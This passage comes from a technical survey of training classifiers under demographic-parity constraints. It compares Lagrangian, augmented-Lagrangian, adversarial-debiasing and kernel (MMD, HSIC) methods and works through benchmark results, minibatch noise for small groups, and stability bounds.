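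|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | last | 11.5 | 10.8 | 31.1 |
| Surrogate for both | last | 12.8 | 10.0 | 32.3 |
| Surrogate for both | small mixture | 0.0 | 2.8 | 36.8 |
| True rate for λ | last | 4.1 | 4.8 | 31.6 |
| True rate for λ | best | 2.8 | 3.6 | 31.3 |
| True rate for λ | small mixture | 0.0 | 1.1 | 31.7 |

When both players used a surrogate, the last classifier violated the constraint more on the training data than a model trained without the constraint. Cotter and colleagues plotted error and violation at every step and found that both oscillated, which they take as a sign that no single equilibrium may exist. The plot fits that explanation, but step sizes that are too large could produce a similar plot, as the λθ example shows.

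On four of their seven datasets, the last classifier was strictly worse on test data than the best one. The tables give one value per method and no spread over seeds, so we can't tell how much of this would change in another run. Cotter and colleagues advise leaving some slack in the constraint, because a larger permitted region makes gradient training more stable. In related work, they compute the violation on data the model did not train on.

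### The objection to random decisions

If the parity classifier is the one that rejects the four qualified applicants in A1, they are the only people whose outcomes depend on chance in the mixture of error-free and parity classifiers. Each is accepted with probability 1/8. An employer who draws one classifier and uses it for everybody will have a gap of either 0.4 or 0, never the mixture's average of 0.05. Drawing separately for each applicant brings the gap close to 0.05 in a large population. With only four people in A1, however, there is a 41% chance that at least one is accepted, which makes the gap 0.1 or more.

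Nachum and Jiang object that a random decision is capricious if each person gets one draw and exploitable if people can apply again. Cotter and colleagues add that randomized classifiers take more memory, are harder to test and debug, and may feel less fair. An employer could fix each applicant's draw in advance, for example from an application number. Applying again would then be pointless, but a rejected applicant could still complain that the decision was left to chance.

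The lottery does have an advantage over any single classifier, which must accept all or none of the four people in A1 because their features are identical. A mixture can accept some of them, and it makes fewer errors on average. On real data, the difference is often small. In the experiments by Cotter and colleagues, the best classifier from a proxy-Lagrangian run was never strictly worse than the small mixture.

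### How often a run is outside its limits

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, counted constraint violations during training. Their constraints, again on COMPAS, limited how much a prediction could change when a defendant's recorded race or gender changed. Training accuracy settled about halfway through. After that, all but one of the constraints were each violated in 30 to 45% of iterations. At least one constraint was violated in 85% of iterations, so a user could not stop the run at any point and expect the model to satisfy them all.

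These are not parity constraints. A single limit on the gap in acceptance rates gives fewer chances of failure than several constraints together, so the figures for individual constraints, which are still high, are the better guide to parity.

Elenter and colleagues also explain why a single model still often works well in practice. They compare the actual model with an ideal one that can represent any function in a convex set. At the best multiplier, the squared difference between the two models' constraint values is at most proportional to ν, which here measures how closely the actual model can approximate the ideal one. A large enough network makes ν small, so randomisation should be unnecessary.

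The theorem requires the loss and the constraints to be convex functions of the model's output. A group's mean probability can satisfy this, but its acceptance rate can't, because it jumps at the threshold. In the example with twenty people, the classifier can already give every cell any score, so a more flexible model would not help. Constraining mean probabilities gives a unique solution without randomisation, but leaves the true acceptance-rate gap at 0.4. With constraints on true acceptance rates, no single classifier is a saddle point. The theorem also describes only the model at the best multiplier, not the steps leading there, so it is compatible with the observed violations.

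### Damping the multiplier

The standard update makes λ a running sum of past violations. When the gap closes, the sum is still high, so the correction continues and overshoots. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi et al., 2024) addresses this with a proportional-integral controller, a tool from control engineering. The controller sets λ from the running sum plus a multiple of the current violation, so λ falls as soon as the violation does. Sohrabi and colleagues treat the model's training step as a black box that receives λ and returns new parameters. The controller then measures the new violation, updates λ and keeps it from going below zero.

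An augmented Lagrangian has a similar effect. For an equality constraint V = 0, it adds a squared penalty, (ρ/2)·V². In the λθ example, setting ρ = 1 makes the distance to the solution shrink by about 5% per step on average instead of growing. A controller with a proportional coefficient of 1 gives nearly the same rate.

In the example with twenty people, the controller can't stop the jumping because no single classifier keeps λ constant. The squared penalty can stop it. If the penalty applies only to a gap above ε, the three classifiers have values of 0.061ρ, 0.15 + 0.00125ρ and 0.20 at λ = 0. For any ρ above 40, the parity classifier has the lowest value. Its gap is within the tolerance, so λ stays at zero and the jumping stops, but its error is 0.20, higher than the mixture's 0.175.

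Switching subgradient methods don't use a multiplier. At each step they estimate the violation from a minibatch, then update the classifier to lower the loss if the estimate is below a small threshold, or to lower the violation otherwise. The original algorithm returns a classifier chosen at random from the later part of the run, so its result depends on chance even if everything else is fixed.

### A benchmark on census data

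Kliachkin and colleagues compared four such algorithms in 2025. They used a network with two hidden layers to predict whether each of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The people were divided into two groups by race, and the constraint limited the difference between the groups' average losses to 0.005.

Two of the algorithms were augmented Lagrangian methods, one of them a smoothed version that also pulls the parameters towards a slowly moving average of their past values. The third was a switching subgradient method. The fourth, Stochastic Ghost, solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss without worsening the constraint violation. It estimates this direction from minibatches of random size and divides by the probability of drawing that size, so a rare large batch can have a very strong effect.

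The table combines tuning results (validation loss and violation, from five runs) with final results from ten runs. Each gap is twice the paper's independence measure, and the penalty applies to differences in accuracy.

| Method | Loss | Violation | Test parity gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.406 ± 0.003 | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.196 ± 0.010 | 0.209 ± 0.019 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.539 ± 0.026 | 0.004 ± 0.005 | 0.182 ± 0.032 | 0.211 ± 0.019 |
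| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.445 ± 0.011 | 0.007 ± 0.008 | 0.116 ± 0.024 | 0.244 ± 0.007 |
| Smoothed version | 0.447 ± 0.012 | 0.007 ± 0.009 | 0.166 ± 0.012 | 0.223 ± 0.013 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.567 ± 0.014 | 0.003 ± 0.003 | 0.206 ± 0.036 | 0.212 ± 0.020 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.475 ± 0.027 | 0.015 ± 0.015 | 0.172 ± 0.048 | 0.239 ± 0.020 |

Every constrained method had a larger spread in the parity gap than plain training, from 1.2 times as large for the smoothed version to almost five times for Stochastic Ghost. The algorithms constrained the groups' losses rather than their acceptance rates, so these results aren't direct evidence about parity constraints. The switching method met its loss constraint best but had the largest parity gap. The plain augmented Lagrangian's low test gap is less convincing because its gap on the training data was 0.166, compared with 0.148 for the smoothed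 version.

Some of Stochastic Ghost's spread may come from a poor setting. The paper gives two different values for one of the method's settings, and the violation in the tuning runs was 0.015 with one and 0.085 with the other.

In the tuning runs, stability depended strongly on step sizes. The plain augmented Lagrangian had a violation of 0.028 ± 0.062 when the parameters and the multiplier both used a step of 0.05, and 0.011 ± 0.010 when only the multiplier's step was reduced to 0.01. With both steps at 0.05, smoothing reduced the spread from 0.062 to 0.029. These spreads include both differences between runs and variation within the last part of each run. For the switching method, halving the constraint step from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the loss from 0.626 to 0.469 but raised the violation from zero to 0.018. The ratio between this method's two step sizes behaves much like a penalty weight,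 so the user still has to tune it.

Kliachkin and colleagues ran a further test on data from Virginia, with five categories of marital status and a limit of 0.05. Without constraints, three groups exceeded the limit. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian met the limit almost exactly at all four combinations of step sizes, with losses between 0.530 and 0.542. A fixed penalty needed more careful tuning, since a weight of 0.3 left a violation of 0.030 and a weight of 0.4 left 0.001. But at 0.4 its loss was 0.512, lower than in any of the four Lagrangian runs. On this task, the multiplier method was easier to tune but did not produce a better model.

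### A layer that corrects each batch

The fairness layer that Troxell and colleagues proposed in 2026 corrects every batch so that the groups' mean outputs meet the tolerance, which leaves no multiplier to oscillate during training. For two groups, with squared distance as the measure of closeness and no other restrictions, the correction is simple. If the difference in means is D > ε and the batch contains n_a and n_b members of the groups, the layer lowers every output in a by

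(D − ε)·n_b/(n_a + n_b)

and raises every output in b by (D − ε)·n_a/(n_a + n_b). The smaller group moves further, and the layer has to know everyone's group when it makes a decision.

Both D and the group sizes come from the batch, so a person's output depends on who else is in the batch. Take an applicant from group a with a score of 0.3, equal group sizes and ε = 0. If D = 0.2, the score falls to 0.2 and the classifier accepts the applicant, but if D = 1, the score falls to −0.2 and the classifier rejects them. The trained network and the applicant are the same in both cases, so fixing the random seed would not prevent the difference.

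Meeting the limit in each batch does not ensure it overall either. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for everyone in a batch with 60 people from a and 40 from b, and 0 for everyone in a batch with 40 from a and 60 from b. The group means are equal within each batch, but over both batches the mean is 0.6 in a and 0.4 in b. Troxell and colleagues prove a bound on how far the overall difference can exceed the limit. The bound grows with the variation in group shares between batches and is zero if every batch has the same shares.

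Small batches are even harder, and a batch of one person has no difference between groups to correct. For these cases, the method uses a multiplier again, this time while the classifier is in use. The multiplier carries over from one batch to the next, rising after a batch that exceeds the limit and falling after one that doesn't. Over a long sequence of batches, the average difference, weighted by batch size, approaches the limit or a value below it. An applicant's result also depends on earlier batches.

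On two face-image tasks with five network designs, the layer was more accurate than a network trained normally and corrected afterwards (for example, 91.8% against 88.8% for one design on CelebA). Models trained with a fixed penalty fell to about 50% on CelebA, because only very large penalty weights met the tight limits. The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of 32 artificial datasets, depending on batch sizes. It did worse on six to eight datasets with tight bounds on the outputs when batches were large. The comparison included no method that adjusts λ during training, and Troxell and colleagues did not measure how many decisions change when the same people arrive in different batches.

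## Penalising dependence with an adversary or a kernel measure

Most methods so far compare the groups by the difference in their acceptance rates or mean outputs. A dependence penalty instead pushes the classifier toward the stronger form of independence, in which both groups have the same distribution of scores. This can reduce accuracy more than requiring equal acceptance rates alone.

### Training against a second network

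In adversarial debiasing, a second network, the adversary, predicts the sensitive attribute from the classifier's output or from one of its internal layers. The classifier's training then lowers its own predictive loss while raising the adversary's loss. Write A for the adversary's loss and α for the weight on it. The classifier minimises

L − αA,

while the adversary minimises A.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary the classifier's probability instead of its decision, so that gradients exist. They also changed the classifier's update. Let g be the gradient of L and h the gradient of A, both with respect to the classifier's parameters θ. The update is

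θ ← θ − η(g − proj_h g − αh), with proj_h g = (g·h/|h|²)h.

The projection removes the part of g that lies along h. Suppose g = (3, 4), h = (0, 1) and α = 1. Without the projection, the step is −η(3, 3), which lowers the adversary's loss by about 3η and so helps it identify the group. With the projection, the step is −η(3, −1), which raises the adversary's loss by about η.

A drawback of the projection is that the parameters can stay still only if the gradients g and h are both zero. Where h is not zero, the step always has a part along h, and where h is zero, the step is −ηg. At a compromise between accuracy and parity, g usually isn't zero, so a run with fixed step sizes keeps moving around the compromise.

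In a small simulation, Zhang and colleagues drew a group label r of 0 or 1 and a noisy feature u whose mean is r. Ordinary logistic regression gave a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r, with acceptance rates of 50% in one group and 92% in the other. Training against a logistic adversary gave a score of about 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, with an acceptance rate of 76% in both groups. The negative weight on r cancels the group difference in u.

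Their test on Adult targeted equalised odds, for which the adversary also sees the true label. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates of men and women became nearly equal. The published counts imply that the parity gap fell from 17 to 10 percentage points. At first, training ran into local minima and often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. They solved this by raising α in proportion to √t, where t is the step number, and shrinking the classifier's step size in proportion to 1/t. The schedule therefore affected which fairness criterion the classifier came close to meeting. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy", and say it diverges quickly if the settings are wrong.

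### How the training fails

An adversary that is too weak misses dependence that matters. In the earlier example of eight people, group a has scores 1, 1, 1 and −3, group b has −1, −1, −1 and 3, and the parity gap is 0.5. A logistic adversary given only the score does best with a weight of zero, because the group means are equal. Its loss is then log 2, or 0.69, the same as guessing. An adversary given the decisions could reach 0.56. A linear adversary therefore misses the same dependence as the linear surrogate. For the Adult dataset, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary an adjustable steepness so that it could learn to respond to the decision itself.

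A very strong adversary can leave the classifier with almost no gradient to learn from. Suppose everyone in group a scores 1, everyone in b scores −1, and the adversary's probability for group a is a sigmoid with steepness k. The gradient with respect to a person's score is 0.27 at k = 1, 0.03 at k = 5 and 0.0005 at k = 10. It shrinks because moving the scores slightly closer together leaves the groups just as easy to tell apart. The groups are more likely to be completely separated in an internal layer with hundreds of dimensions than in a single score.

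The two networks can also cycle. Close to parity, with equal groups, the logistic adversary's loss is roughly

log 2 − wδ/4 + w²s/8,

where w is its weight on the score, δ is the difference in mean scores and s is the mean squared score. The product wδ has the same form as the λθ game in the previous section, so w and δ can chase each other. The w² term dampens the cycle, but only weakly if scores are small.

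Finally, training can collapse to constant predictions, which contain no information about the group. In the example of twenty people, giving everyone a probability of one half has a predictive loss of 0.69. A better classifier accepts A2 and B2 with certainty and gives the other fourteen people a probability of 2/7. Its predictions also contain no information about the group, but its predictive loss is 0.42. At α = 100, which the √t schedule reaches after 10,000 steps, this advantage of 0.27 has the same effect on L − αA as a difference of 0.0027 in the adversary's loss, and minibatch noise can easily be larger than that.

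### Why a defeated adversary does not prove independence

Zhang and colleagues prove that a classifier satisfies parity if the adversary is the best possible predictor of the group from the classifier's output and its loss still equals the entropy of the group label, which is the loss from knowing only the group shares. If the output depended on the group, the best predictor would have a lower loss. But a real adversary may fail to predict the group because it is too simple, its learning rate is too low, or the classifier has just changed.

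A better test freezes the classifier and trains new networks, called probes, to recover the attribute. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* did this for chest X-ray disease classifiers trained against an adversary that read an internal layer. The experiments covered eight adversary strengths and five seeds. The probes still recovered sex with an average AUC of about 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, but the average parity gaps were only 0.07 for edema and 0.05 for an enlarged heart. The standard deviations of these gaps were 0.02 and 0.03, and may include differences between strengths as well as seeds.

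The parity gap can be small even if the internal layer contains group information, because the final layer may not use it. Retraining the final layer or moving the threshold could then widen the gap again. Some of the adversarial runs had small gaps because the classifier had become worse at diagnosis.

An adversary that reads only the output does not restrict the internal layers. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the last internal layer of models trained on Adult. The probes identified sex with a balanced accuracy of 72% for the unconstrained model and 80% for the adversarially trained one, even though adversarial training reduced the parity gap.

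### Measures that need no adversary

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares how similar people's scores are within groups and between them. It uses a kernel k(z, z′), a similarity that equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards zero as they move apart. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(z − z′)²/(2σ²)), with width σ. Then

MMD² = (mean k within a) + (mean k within b) − 2·(mean k between a and b).

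With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, MMD² is zero only if both groups have the same distribution of scores. For the eight people and σ = 1, the mean similarity is 0.625 within each group and 0.127 between them, so MMD² is 2 × 0.625 − 2 × 0.127 = 1.00. The linear adversary detected no dependence in the same scores.

The width matters a great deal. The last column gives the derivative of MMD² with respect to the score of one accepted member of group a.

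| Width σ | MMD² | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With a very narrow kernel, people from different groups have no measurable similarity, so a small change in a score has no effect on the penalty. A very wide kernel measures almost nothing except the difference in means, which is zero here. These problems resemble those of an adversary that is too strong or too weak, but the user can see the kernel's width and keep it fixed.

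The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, measures whether people with similar scores also tend to have similar values of the sensitive attribute. For n people, its usual estimate is

HSIC = tr(K H M H)/(n − 1)²,

where K holds the similarities between scores, M holds those between attributes, H subtracts row and column means, and tr is the sum of the diagonal. With two groups and a similarity of 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC is 2(p_a·p_b)² times MMD², apart from a small-sample factor. Here p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of the data. For the eight people, HSIC is 0.16.

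Under this formula, the same MMD² contributes about 28 times less to HSIC when one group is 5% of the data than when the groups are equal in size, so a penalty weight λ that works on one dataset may be far too small on another. Some implementations normalise HSIC, which changes this scaling.

Rényi correlation, also called maximal correlation, is the largest ordinary correlation between any function of the score and any function of the attribute. It is zero only when the two are independent. For two yes-or-no variables it is the absolute correlation, which is 0.5 between decision and group for the eight people. For their scores it is 1, because a function can assign one value to the scores 1 and −3 and another to −1 and 3, which identifies the group perfectly. In any sample where no two people from different groups have the same score, the correlation is 1 if the functions are unrestricted,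 so the user has to limit them. Searching for the best function during training is much like training an adversary.

A density estimate replaces each score with a bell curve of width b and adds up the area above the threshold. The estimated acceptance rate is the mean of Φ(z/b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the eight people, the estimated gap is 0.26 at b = 1 and 0.47 at b = 0.5, compared with the true gap of 0.50. Used this way, the density estimate is a bounded surrogate like the sigmoid, and a small width has the same effect as a large steepness.

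| Penalty | Main settings apart from its weight |
|---|---|
| Adversary | network design, learning rate, number of updates per classifier step, schedule for α |
| MMD and HSIC | type and width of kernel, batch size |
| Rényi correlation | permitted functions and how to search them |
| Density estimate | width of the bell curves |

With a fixed kernel, the penalty is an ordinary function of θ, so there is no second network that could train too slowly or too quickly relative to the classifier. The objective can still have several local minima.

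Shkabrii and colleagues tested different kernels on CelebA with five seeds. Without a constraint, the parity gap was 53 percentage points. With a Gaussian kernel, it was between 18 and 25 points at five widths from 2 to 10. A Matérn kernel gave nearly the same average gap as the best Gaussian. A Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak where two points coincide, gave a gap of 35.4 ± 6.6 points, compared with 18.3 ± 1.1 for the Gaussian. The gap depended much less on the Gaussian's width than on whether the kernel was Gaussian or Laplacian.

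### The FFB benchmark

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared methods under the same data preparation in 45,079 experiments on tabular, image and text data, plotting accuracy against fairness for many penalty weights. For most methods, a larger weight gave a smaller gap. For adversarial debiasing, the points were scattered with no consistent trade-off, and changing the weight did not reliably control the result, even with gradient reversal, a common way of training both networks together, used to improve stability. HSIC had the best overall trade-off but did relatively worse on images.

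During training on tabular and image data, the fairness measures varied more between runs than accuracy did. LAFTR had the most stable fairness curves. It also uses an adversary, but it trains an internal representation that must allow the inputs to be reconstructed. An adversary therefore doesn't always make training unstable. Han and colleagues also found that the fairness measures were stable when they lowered the learning rate in stages and stopped training once the rate was below 0.00001.

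Their unconstrained results are a useful baseline for judging such variation. Over ten trials with different seeds and data splits, the gap between men and women on Adult was 16.7 ± 0.7 percentage points. The gap between age groups was 10.9 ± 4.3 on Bank Marketing and 12.2 ± 6.0 on German, a credit dataset of 1,000 people.

### FairSplit and variation between seeds

Shkabrii and colleagues followed the FFB protocol with five seeds per method. For each method, they chose the settings with the smallest validation gap among those that kept at least 95% of the unconstrained model's average precision. Average precision measures how well the scores rank people. The table gives it and the parity gaps in percentage points. The sensitive attribute is sex, and the CelebA task is to predict the label "attractive".

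| Method | Adult gap | Adult precision | CelebA gap | CelebA precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.4 ± 0.6 | 76.7 ± 0.5 | 52.8 ± 0.8 | 84.5 ± 0.4 |
| Adversary | 6.1 ± 5.7 | 72.8 ± 2.6 | 45.9 ± 3.4 | 84.9 ± 0.7 |
| HSIC on predictions | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 73.0 ± 0.4 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 81.3 ± 0.5 |
| MMD-based method | 3.7 ± 0.8 | 73.1 ± 1.0 | 37.1 ± 13.3 | 80.4 ± 4.6 |
| Prejudice remover | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 74.5 ± 0.4 | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 80.6 ± 0.2 |
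| FairSplit | 1.0 ± 0.9 | 72.9 ± 0.9 | 18.3 ± 1.1 | 80.4 ± 1.1 |

On Adult, the gap varied about ten times as much between seeds with the adversary as without any constraint, while HSIC did not increase the variation. This is the clearest numerical evidence here for preferring a kernel measure. But the MMD-based method varied by far the most on CelebA, so removing the adversary doesn't guarantee stability. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the adversary, because the reported tuning covers only its penalty weight, and its learning rate and design can matter just as much.

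FairSplit applies HSIC to an internal layer. It divides the layer's dimensions into a "fair space", which the final layer uses for predictions, and a "sensitive space", which it ignores. Training reduces HSIC with the sensitive attribute in the fair space and increases it in the sensitive space. For each dimension, the method computes

V_s/(V_y + V_s),

where V_y is the variation among people with the same label and V_s the variation among people in the same group. It smooths this value over training steps and keeps the dimension for prediction if the result is above one half. A dimension with V_y = 2 and V_s = 6 scores 0.75 and stays.

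On Adult, FairSplit had a smaller average gap than HSIC applied to predictions, but a slightly larger spread. Training can also collapse without an adversary. When Shkabrii and colleagues removed the HSIC term from the fair space on CelebA, the gap was 51.7 ± 26.6 and one of the five runs collapsed to constant predictions.

They also prove that the difference in the groups' mean outputs is at most a constant times the square root of HSIC in the fair space. The bound was twice the measured difference on Adult and 14 times the measured difference on COMPAS, where the smallest of four groups made up 5% of the data. Like other guarantees about means, the bound does not limit the gap in acceptance rates.

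### How much independence costs

In an exploratory study of edema on chest X-rays, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* compared 51 configurations of various methods. The unconstrained classifier had a diagnostic AUC of 0.84, and probes recovered sex with an AUC of 0.96. With MMD and HSIC, at five settings each, the probe AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.65 and the diagnostic AUC to between 0.77 and 0.82. The best probe AUC for an ensemble of adversaries was 0.52. A classifier with constant output also passed the probe test, but its diagnostic AUC was 0.50. These runs used a single seed, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

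Part of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If a share π_a of group a and π_b of group b is qualified, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least |π_a − π_b| − |G|. Among the twenty people, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, so at parity the error rates must add up to at least 0.4, which corresponds to the minimum of four errors.

Requiring independence in an internal layer can reduce performance by more than this minimum. On the Dutch census data, the unconstrained AUC was 0.90. Making the score nearly independent of sex reduced it to 0.81, and doing the same for the internal representation reduced it to 0.71. Both methods brought the parity gap below 0.01. On this evidence, penalising the score is the better choice for a user who needs only equal acceptance rates.

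### Continuous attributes and many groups

Adversaries are most attractive when the sensitive attribute has many values or is continuous, such as age or income. A penalty on pairwise gaps needs 190 comparisons for 20 groups, and for a continuous attribute the user must first divide people into bands. An adversary can instead predict the value directly, using a regression loss. Zhang and colleagues tried this on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), with a continuous measure of how gendered a word is as the sensitive attribute. Several stereotyped analogies disappeared in their examples, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure a parity gap or variation between runs.

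A regression adversary can also miss some kinds of dependence. If it is linear, defeating it removes only the linear relationship between the classifier's output and the protected attribute. A classifier that accepts mainly young and old people could then pass, even though its acceptance rate depends strongly on age.

HSIC covers the same cases without a second network, because handling the attribute requires only a kernel. It also works unchanged with several groups. On a face dataset with three racial groups and three age classes to predict, FairSplit reduced the largest gap from 27.9 ± 1.4 to 12.6 ± 1.1 percentage points. The number of kernel entries grows with the square of the batch size, reaching about a million for a batch of 1,024 people, but Shkabrii and colleagues measured only 17 to 22% more training time than without a constraint.

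An adversary is therefore easiest to justify when no suitable kernel is available, for example when the attribute combines many characteristics or is a passage of text. A network can learn which features of such an attribute matter, whereas a kernel with a poorly chosen width may assign the same similarity to every pair of people.

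## Small groups and changes in the training data

Training estimates each group's acceptance rate from a limited number of people, whichever penalty or constraint the user chooses. If one group is small, replacing a few of its members can change its estimated rate and therefore the classifier.

### How precisely a sample measures the gap

Suppose a fixed classifier accepts members of group a at rate r_a and members of group b at rate r_b. In a random sample with N_a and N_b people from the two groups, the measured gap has variance

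r_a(1 − r_a)/N_a + r_b(1 − r_b)/N_b.

Since r(1 − r) is at most ¼, the variance is at most ¼(1/N_a + 1/N_b). For the full Adult dataset, with about 32,650 men and 16,190 women, the standard deviation is therefore at most 0.005. For a minibatch with 61 people from one group and 3 from the other, the limit is 0.30, nearly all of it due to the smaller group. Doubling the 61 to 122 lowers the limit only to 0.29, while doubling the 3 to 6 lowers it to 0.21.

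If the minority makes up 5% of the data, a random batch of 64 contains about three of its members on average and none 3.8% of the time. The gap in acceptance rates is undefined when a batch has no minority members. If the program sets the missing rate to zero, the parity term will push down the majority's rate for no reason, so it is safer to skip that term for the step.

### Penalties computed on batches

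Noise that averages out over many steps does little lasting harm, but the noise in a squared or absolute gap doesn't average out. In batches with n_a and n_b people from the two groups, the squared surrogate value has the average

G_φ² + s_a²/n_a + s_b²/n_b,

where s_a² and s_b² are the variances of the surrogate φ within each group. The last two terms remain even if the groups' averages are equal. For the batch of 61 and 3, acceptance rates of one half and a surrogate close to the true decision, they add up to 0.087, as much as a real gap of 0.30 would contribute.

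Gradient descent also lowers these extra terms, which it can do by making outputs within the small group more similar. The penalty therefore pushes the classifier towards accepting or rejecting the whole group, even when the groups' acceptance rates are already equal. Changing the batch size changes the strength of this effect, so it changes the objective as well as the noise. The absolute gap has a similar bias. In the same example, it averages about 0.25 although the true gap is zero.

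A signed sum avoids the bias if it uses the group counts from the full dataset:

(N/n) · [(sum of φ over a's members in the batch)/N_a − (sum of φ over b's members in the batch)/N_b],

where n is the batch size and N the size of the dataset. Each person appears in a batch with probability n/N, so the average over batches is exactly G_φ. A batch without members of b causes no difficulty either.

The drawback is more noise, because the number of minority members now varies from batch to batch. With acceptance rates of one half and a 5% minority, the standard deviation is 0.41. Subtracting the overall acceptance rate from every φ before summing reduces it to 0.29 and adds no bias. The subtraction doesn't affect the gradient, but it makes the value that a multiplier tracks steadier.

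The signed sum suits a penalty of the form λG_φ. The gradient of a squared penalty is 2G_φ times the gradient of G_φ, and estimating these two factors from independent batches keeps their product correct on average. Khatti and colleagues recommend another option, which is to draw a fixed number of people from each group. With 32 from each, the largest possible standard deviation of the batch gap falls from 0.30 to 0.125. The user then has to reweight the predictive loss, or the minority will count for half of it.

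### Ten splits of the same dataset

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) showed in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* that a method's fairness results can vary with the training sample. They ran each method on ten random splits of a dataset, using two thirds of the people for training and one third for testing. Their main fairness measure was the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate divided by the other group's. On the Adult dataset, this ratio varied widely between splits.

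Friedler and colleagues plotted this variation. Huang and Vishnoi (2019), in *Stable and Fair Classification*, reported a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points for the prejudice remover when the sensitive attribute was race, and 4.1 points for the covariance constraint when it was sex.

A ratio can make such changes look larger than they are. If the classifier accepts 25% of men, a change of 0.041 in the ratio is a change of about one percentage point in women's acceptance rate. Each split also changes the test set, which is a third of Adult. With acceptance rates of 25% and 8%, the change of test set alone would give the ratio a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the rest of the variation would have to come from the training data. Huang and Vishnoi later obtained the same 0.041 with a single fixed test set, so the training sample alone can cause this much variation.

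Small groups increased the instability. When Friedler and colleagues combined race and sex into one attribute, creating more and smaller groups, the covariance method's results varied much more than they did for race or sex alone.

Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, inspected the benchmark's code and criticised it for choosing the fairness methods' settings on the test data, not fixing the seeds for the splits, and not tuning the classifiers underneath some of the methods. They could not reproduce the results directly, but they saw a similar level of variation with default settings. When they tuned the classifiers on the German credit data, using 16 seeds, in many cases accuracy rose and the fairness measures varied less. They suggest that the variation in earlier studies was often due to a lack of tuning.

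This is a fair objection to the results for methods that alter the data or the predictions around an ordinary classifier. It applies less to the two figures above, because Friedler and colleagues did tune the fairness methods themselves. Tuning also can't remove sampling error. The German test sets contained 200 people, about 60 of them women, so the gap measured for any fixed classifier can have a standard deviation of nearly 0.08.

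The training data can also change without a new sample, when researchers clean or encode the same records differently. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) ranked models on the Bank dataset under different processing choices. Rankings by F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, had an average correlation of 0.75 between choices. Rankings by equalised odds had an average correlation of 0.04, so the fairest model under one choice could be among the least fair under another. Training methods designed for fairness gave similarly unstable rankings. Schelter and colleagues, by contrast, found that filling in missing values in the Adult dataset instead of deleting incomplete records had no significant effect on the ratio of acceptance rates.

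The results of Friedler and colleagues are still a standard reference. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), for example, cites them on sensitivity to how the data is split. But the fairness methods in their benchmark date from 2010 to 2017, and ten splits give only a rough estimate of standard deviations.

### A size regulariser for stability

One person can matter a great deal, as with the outlier that ruined the linear penalty or the single label that settled the outcome for eight of the twenty people. Huang and Vishnoi looked for a guarantee against this. They call a training method uniformly stable if replacing any one training case changes the loss on any person by at most a small fixed amount. To achieve this, they minimise

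L(f) + β‖f‖² subject to a convex parity constraint,

where f is the classifier and ‖f‖ is its size. For a linear model, ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Let σ be the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the score, which is 1 for the logistic loss. Let κ be the largest length of any person's feature vector. The theorem then limits the change in loss to

σ²κ²/(βN).

The proof applies the strong-convexity argument for SearchFair to a replaced person instead of a changed λ. Let f be the best classifier for the original sample and f′ the best one after the replacement, a distance d apart. In each problem, the other classifier's objective is higher than the minimum by at least βd². The two objectives differ only in one person's loss, divided by N, so adding the inequalities gives

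2βd² ≤ 2σκd/N, and therefore d ≤ σκ/(βN).

A score can then change by at most κd, and a loss by at most σκd, which is the theorem's bound. In Huang and Vishnoi's experiments, N was about 27,000. With β = 0.02 and features scaled so that κ = 1, no score could change by more than 0.002, so decisions could change only for people whose scores were within 0.002 of the threshold.

The regulariser also reduces accuracy somewhat. If the best fair classifier has size at most B, the expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most σ²κ²/(βN) + βB². Choosing β = σκ/(B√N) makes the two terms equal. For B = 5, this gives β ≈ 0.0012, much smaller than the values of 0.01 to 0.05 that Huang and Vishnoi tested.

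### A gap in the proof

Huang and Vishnoi's proof treats the constraint as fixed, but they define it on the training sample, so the set of permitted classifiers changes when one person in the sample changes. This weakens the argument, because the objective at f′ must exceed the original problem's minimum only if f′ satisfies that problem's constraint. The same condition applies to f in the other problem.

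Suppose 10,000 people have a single feature, +1 for the qualified and −1 for the unqualified, and the score is w times this feature. Group a has 9,990 members, half of them qualified. Group b has ten, six of them qualified, so the mean scores differ by 0.2w. If the constraint limits this difference to 0.2, w can be at most 1. If one qualified member of b is replaced with an unqualified one, the mean scores are equal for any w, so the constraint no longer limits w. With β = 0.02, the best w is then about 2.3, and everyone else's loss falls from 0.31 to 0.10, whereas the theorem would allow a change of only 0.005.

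The bound therefore holds for a constraint fixed in advance, for example one computed on separate data, but not in general for one computed on the training sample. Huang and Vishnoi extend it to penalties as well, and there the same proof can take the change into account. For a linear surrogate, replacing one member of b with another limits the change in any score to

(κ²/β)·(σ/N + λ/N_b).

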